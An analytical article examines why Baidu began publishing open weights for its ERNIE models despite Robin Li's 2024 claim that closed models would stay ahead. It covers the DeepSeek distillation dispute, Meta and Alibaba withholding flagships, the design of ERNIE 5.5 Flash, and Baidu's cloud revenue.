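Open models may also owe part of their ability to closed ones. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid using that output to develop competing products. In September, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers denied in documents released with the paper that R1's success depended on its rivals' output.

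*DeepSeek-R1* concedes that V3's base version may have picked up some knowledge indirectly from OpenAI's models. The base version learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, and some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek maintains that it "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" in the last stage of this early training.

R1-Zero is the best evidence for DeepSeek's side. It learned to reason from rewards for correct answers, without worked examples, so it didn't need a closed model's help to improve on AIME. But its training started from V3's base version, and nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much the stray answers had helped that model. The dispute has since spread to other Chinese developers. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 unsettled financial markets in summer 2026, DW reported accusations of intellectual property theft.

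If the accusations are true, open developers need closed ones to go first and could hardly take a lasting lead, as Li told his staff. But copying would also keep them close behind. The gap would grow only if closed developers cut off open developers' access to their models' answers, and the measurements up to December 2026 show no sign that they have.

### Who still publishes a flagship

Some developers that once led in open models now withhold the weights of their strongest models. Meta, which had published Llama 3.1 405B, offered its Muse Spark model in April 2026 only as a service. On Epoch AI's index, Muse Spark scored 155.1, compared with 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open model that month, and 159.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, open models would have been about 4 points behind instead of 8.

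Alibaba has done the same with some of its large models, including Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in the spring of 2026, but it gained less of an advantage. Qwen3-Max scored 144.9, slightly below the 145.8 of an open Qwen model from July, although Qwen3-Max's score was very uncertain.

Meta's and Alibaba's choices fit Li's view that companies earn more from closed models. They also suggest that open models could fall behind in another way, if their developers stop publishing the best ones. So far, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have filled the gap by continuing to release large open models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes the newest of these as Moonshot's flagship.

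American companies have also published open models, but weaker ones. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before GPT-5, which scored 9 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026. Ergo became the best American open model, 175 days behind the closed frontier and about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

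## Why did Baidu open its own models?

In February 2025, ten months after Li's prediction, Baidu announced that it would open-source its next family of models, ERNIE 4.5. Li explained that opening a model gets more people to use it. By then Baidu had lost its early lead in chatbots and its growth was coming from cloud computing, so it had less to lose than in 2024 by giving a model away. There is little sign that Li had changed his mind about whether open or closed models are more capable.

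### The decision of February 2025

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Li spoke at a summit in Dubai. *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up* (Lim, 2025) reports that he acknowledged how fast inference costs were falling, but said that "you just cannot stop investing" while the technology changes so quickly. Despite DeepSeek's low training costs, he evidently still believed that leading in AI depends on money.

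Two days later, Baidu said ERNIE Bot would be free for everyone from 1 April. Lim (2025) reports in *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product* that Baidu credited lower inference costs. But DeepSeek and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had also just started a new round of price cuts. Dao Insights reported that the free chatbot came across as an admission of defeat. Within days, Baidu also promised to open the ERNIE 4.5 models from 30 June.

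On Baidu's earnings call of 18 February, a Citigroup analyst asked why the company was opening its models. According to StatementDog's transcript, *百度 (BIDU) 2024 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, Li replied that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that "open sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption", since people try an open model out of curiosity. He added that the decision rested on "our deep confidence in our technology leadership". In the same answer, he said that ERNIE's last major upgrade had been in October 2023, sixteen months earlier.

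Li's point about adoption contradicts what he had told his staff in April 2024, that one more open model would make little difference in a market that already had several. By 2025 there were more and better open models, so by that logic Baidu had even less reason to release its own. But DeepSeek had shown that an open release could make a company famous around the world.

Li said on the call that a model, whether open or closed, becomes valuable only when it solves real problems on a large scale. He did not say that open models had caught up.

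### DeepSeek in Baidu's products

Baidu was already using DeepSeek's models. By mid-March 2025 it had built R1into its search engine, which Fortune called its "bread-and-butter business". Shen Dou, the head of Baidu's cloud division, told analysts on the February call that the Qianfan platform offered both V3 and R1 to business customers.

Baidu's decision to put DeepSeek's R1, a competitor's open model, into its main product is better evidence of its opinion of R1 than a speech would be. It doesn't prove that Baidu thought R1 was better than ERNIE, because many users were asking for DeepSeek by name and R1's permissive licence made it easy to add.

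On 16 March, Baidu launched ERNIE 4.5 and X1, a reasoning model that competed with R1. The company said ERNIE 4.5 beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at generating text.

At Create 2025 on 25 April, a year after his keynote at the same conference, Li criticised DeepSeek as slow, expensive and limited to text, and presented faster "Turbo" versions of ERNIE 4.5 and X1. He had made the same complaints about the speed and cost of open models in 2024. V3 and R1 could not handle images, as he said, but that had nothing to do with publishing weights, and some of the models Baidu opened two months later could handle them. The speech shows that Li still considered the leading open models inefficient after he had decided to open his own.

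### Which models Baidu opened

As promised, Baidu published ten variants of ERNIE 4.5 on 30 June 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. The smallest had 0.3 billion parameters and the largest 424 billion. The larger ones used a mixture-of-experts design, so the 424-billion model used only 47 billion of its parameters for each token.

In its technical report, Baidu compared a text-only version with 300 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, and reported higher scores on 22 of 28 tests. Both were base models, which have been trained on text but not yet trained further to be useful assistants. Baidu's model took up less than half the memory, but it used 47 billion parameters for each token against DeepSeek's 37 billion, so it needed about a quarter more arithmetic per token. DeepSeek-V3 was six months old by then. The comparison supports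 Baidu's claim to have a competitive open model, but it doesn't show that Baidu had the best model of any kind.

The ten variants did not include X1 or the Turbo models. Li had told analysts that ERNIE 4.5 would be Baidu's best model ever and that he wanted to make it easier for customers to try. By the time customers could download it, Baidu was selling newer versions that were not available for download.

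| Model | Launch | What Baidu did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | March 2025 | Published ten variants on 30 June 2025 |
| ERNIE X1 | March 2025 | Kept them |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo and X1 Turbo | April 2025 | Kept them |
| ERNIE 5.0 | November 2025 | Kept them |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | 5 November 2026 | Published them at launch, under Baidu's own licence |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | 11 November 2026 | Published them on 24 November, under Apache 2.0 |

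In November 2025, Baidu kept its new flagship, ERNIE 5.0, closed, and at about the same time released a small open model for understanding images. Much like Alibaba, it was then giving away smaller models and charging for its strongest. That is compatible with what Li said in 2024, since a company can believe that closed models make the money and still use open ones as advertising.

### ERNIE 5.5

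ERNIE 5.0 did not restore Baidu's position. In August 2026, the company's management promised to return ERNIE to the top tier. In July, Baidu had put its general-purpose models under Sun Tianxiang, who had led the development of MOSS, one of the first open ChatGPT-style models from China, according to 周 and 林 (2026) in *低调追赶的文心，一口气打出了快、省、开源三张牌*. They write that ERNIE had started early but never met expectations.

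The first major open release after his arrival was ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, on 5 November. Baidu published the weights from the end of the first stage of training, which used 33.5 trillion tokens. *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) explains that Baidu wanted to spare other developers the cost of this stage so that they could spend their money on adapting the model to their own purposes.

The model is designed to run with little computing power. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains 512 small networks, called experts, and sends each token to ten of them, plus one that handles every token. As a result, the model uses 14 billion of its 280 billion parameters for each token.

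Baidu also reduced the memory that long documents take up. A language model normally stores a record of every earlier token in each of its layers, so that it can refer back to it. ERNIE 5.5 Flash has 43 layers, and only 6 of them keep a record of every token. The other 37 compress each block of 128 tokens into a single record, apart from the most recent ones. For a text of a million tokens, the number of records is roughly

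6 × 1,000,000 + 37 × (1,000,000 ÷ 128) ≈ 6.3 million,

compared with 43 million if every layer kept everything. That is about 15 percent as many, although the records differ in size, so the saving in memory is not exactly the same. Two years after Li had criticised open models as inefficient, his own company was publishing one whose main selling point was efficiency.

Baidu compared Flash Base with three open base models of similar size, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion at a time. 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026) reports that Baidu claimed the best results for a model of this size, especially in reasoning, programming and long texts. Baidu ran these tests itself and did not include the closed models at the frontier.

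TrustList's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* describes the licence of Flash Base as Baidu's own and advises companies to read the terms before using the model commercially. ChinaTechNews was too generous in calling the licence open-source.

Baidu trained Flash Preview further for programming, office work and tasks with many steps. It first offered the model on 11 November as a service on Qianfan, and released the weights thirteen days later, as TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) reports. The model has a standard licence, so anyone, including Baidu's competitors in cloud computing, may now run it or sell access to it.

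Its early results were good for a fairly small model. 钛媒体's *实测百度文心5.5 Flash Preview* puts it second among open models and fourth among Chinese models in a ranking for building web pages, behind much larger models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Baidu's own comparison on eight tests, it came first in two and second in four. Some of those scores came from the models' developers, so 周 and 林 advise treating the comparison only as a rough guide.

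Baidu has not announced a larger ERNIE 5.5. Its website lists ERNIE 5.1, 5.0 and 4.5 beside Flash Base, and Sun has promised only to finish Flash and drop "Preview" from its name. Developers usually use "Flash" for the fast, cheap model in a family, so a bigger one may follow. If it does, Baidu's decision on whether to publish it will be a better test of the company's policy than Flash was.

Baidu has not opened all its models. On 12 November it launched two more ERNIE models, one it first built for its search engine and one for video characters with expressive faces. 赵 (2026) reports in *百度发布两款应用模型，李彦宏：会持续研发基础大模型* that Baidu offers both to companies as a service on Qianfan. At the same event, Li said Baidu would keep investing in more advanced general-purpose models, but he did not say whether they would be open.

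### Three explanations

Baidu may have opened its models because DeepSeek convinced Li that open models could be as good as closed ones, but the evidence is mixed. Baidu's use of R1 in its search engine and Li's remark about learning from DeepSeek support this explanation. However, the lesson he described was about adoption rather than ability, and two months later he was criticising DeepSeek's models. He would also have had little reason to keep ERNIE 5.0 closed if he had concluded that openness makes models better.

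Another explanation, close to Li's own, is that Baidu wanted developers and cloud customers. Li told analysts that open models would lead more developers to recognise ERNIE's value, and Shen told them that Baidu's cloud could run any model on its platform well and cheaply. Li had reminded his staff in 2024 that open models come without computing power. Like Alibaba, Baidu could now give a model away and rent out the chips to run it.

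Revenue from Baidu's AI cloud infrastructure has since grown, reaching 8.2 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, 94 percent more than a year earlier (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*). Revenue from renting out AI chips rose 191 percent, and revenue from outside customers' use of models on Qianfan rose 1,159 percent, probably from a low starting point.

These figures show that Baidu could do well out of AI without keeping ERNIE to itself, so opening it had become less risky. They can't show that opening ERNIE brought in the customers. The quarter ended on 30 September, before Baidu published any ERNIE 5.5 model. Companies that rent chips may use them for DeepSeek or their own models, and Qianfan also sells other developers' models.

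In autumn 2026 Baidu also opened Ciyuansuo, a marketplace where other companies sell access to models. Li said customers struggled to choose because sellers charged very different prices for the same model and quality varied. Baidu checks that sellers provide the model they advertise. After a month the marketplace was handling more than 50 million calls a day, according to 财经网's *百度世界2026* (2026). That is far fewer than the 1.65 billion a day that ERNIE handled in December 2024, but the marketplace gives Baidu another way to profit from models it did not make.

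Alibaba's example may also have encouraged Baidu. Alibaba had spent years publishing its Qwen models, and Yicai reported in October 2026 that Alibaba's cloud had 46.6 percent of the Chinese market for language models sold as a service, according to the research firm IDC. But Alibaba was a much larger cloud company than Baidu to begin with.

The remaining explanation is Baidu's weak position in the market. A company whose model few people choose loses little income by publishing it and may gain attention. By early 2025, ByteDance's and Moonshot's chatbots had overtaken ERNIE Bot in popularity, and developers around the world knew Qwen and DeepSeek better than ERNIE.

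Opening ERNIE 4.5 did not reverse this. *百度做AI，是“赶晚集”还是长期主义？* (李, 2026) reports that in September 2026 ByteDance's Doubao had 419 million monthly users and DeepSeek had 123 million. The average Doubao user opened it 72 times a month, compared with fewer than 20 times for the average ERNIE user.

Baidu's older business was also in trouble. Its advertising revenue fell by 22 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its main app lost about 40 million monthly users in a single quarter. On 17 November, its shares in Hong Kong fell to a record low, as 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026) reports. Yet Baidu still had 276.6 billion yuan in cash and investments. It had money, a closed model and a head start when it lost its place to a company that gave its models away, which counts against Li's argument that money buys a growing lead.

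Baidu's weak competitive position and its wish for cloud customers together best explain the change. They account for its timing, just after R1 had drawn attention away from ERNIE, and for Baidu's habit of opening some models while selling others. They also explain why Baidu moved towards openness while Meta and Alibaba, which had stronger models to sell, were beginning to withhold theirs. Baidu may also have changed its mind about how capable open models are, but the other two reasons are enough to explain the decision.

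### What Li has and has not taken back

In February 2025, Li in effect withdrew his claim that there is little point in opening large models, saying that opening them helps adoption. Baidu has since acted on that view by opening its own models.

Li doesn't appear to have withdrawn his forecast that open models would fall further behind, or his claim that closed ones would always be more capable. He also hasn't said he was wrong about the business of open models, although his view of where the profits are has changed. In November 2026 he said that selling tokens was currently more profitable than selling applications, but that applications would eventually earn more. If he is right, a developer could afford to give its model away and charge for the products built on it. So far Baidu's own results suggest otherwise, since its revenue from AI applications did not grow in the year to the third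 quarter.

Li repeated part of his old argument on 12 November 2026, when he listed mistakes that Baidu had made with AI. In the early days of large models, he said, Baidu's engineers were keen on fine-tuning open ones, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. The fine-tuned models did well at first, but newer models soon overtook them. Baidu therefore forbade its business departments to train models and left the work to a central team, according to *李彦宏：AI变革时代百度踩过这些坑* (刘, 2026).

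This supports Li's 2024 warning that modified copies of open models miss later upgrades, but fine-tuned closed models miss their successors' upgrades too. It also means that some of Baidu's own engineers had chosen open models over ERNIE. Only a week before he told the story, Baidu had published ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base so that other companies could train it further for their own tasks.
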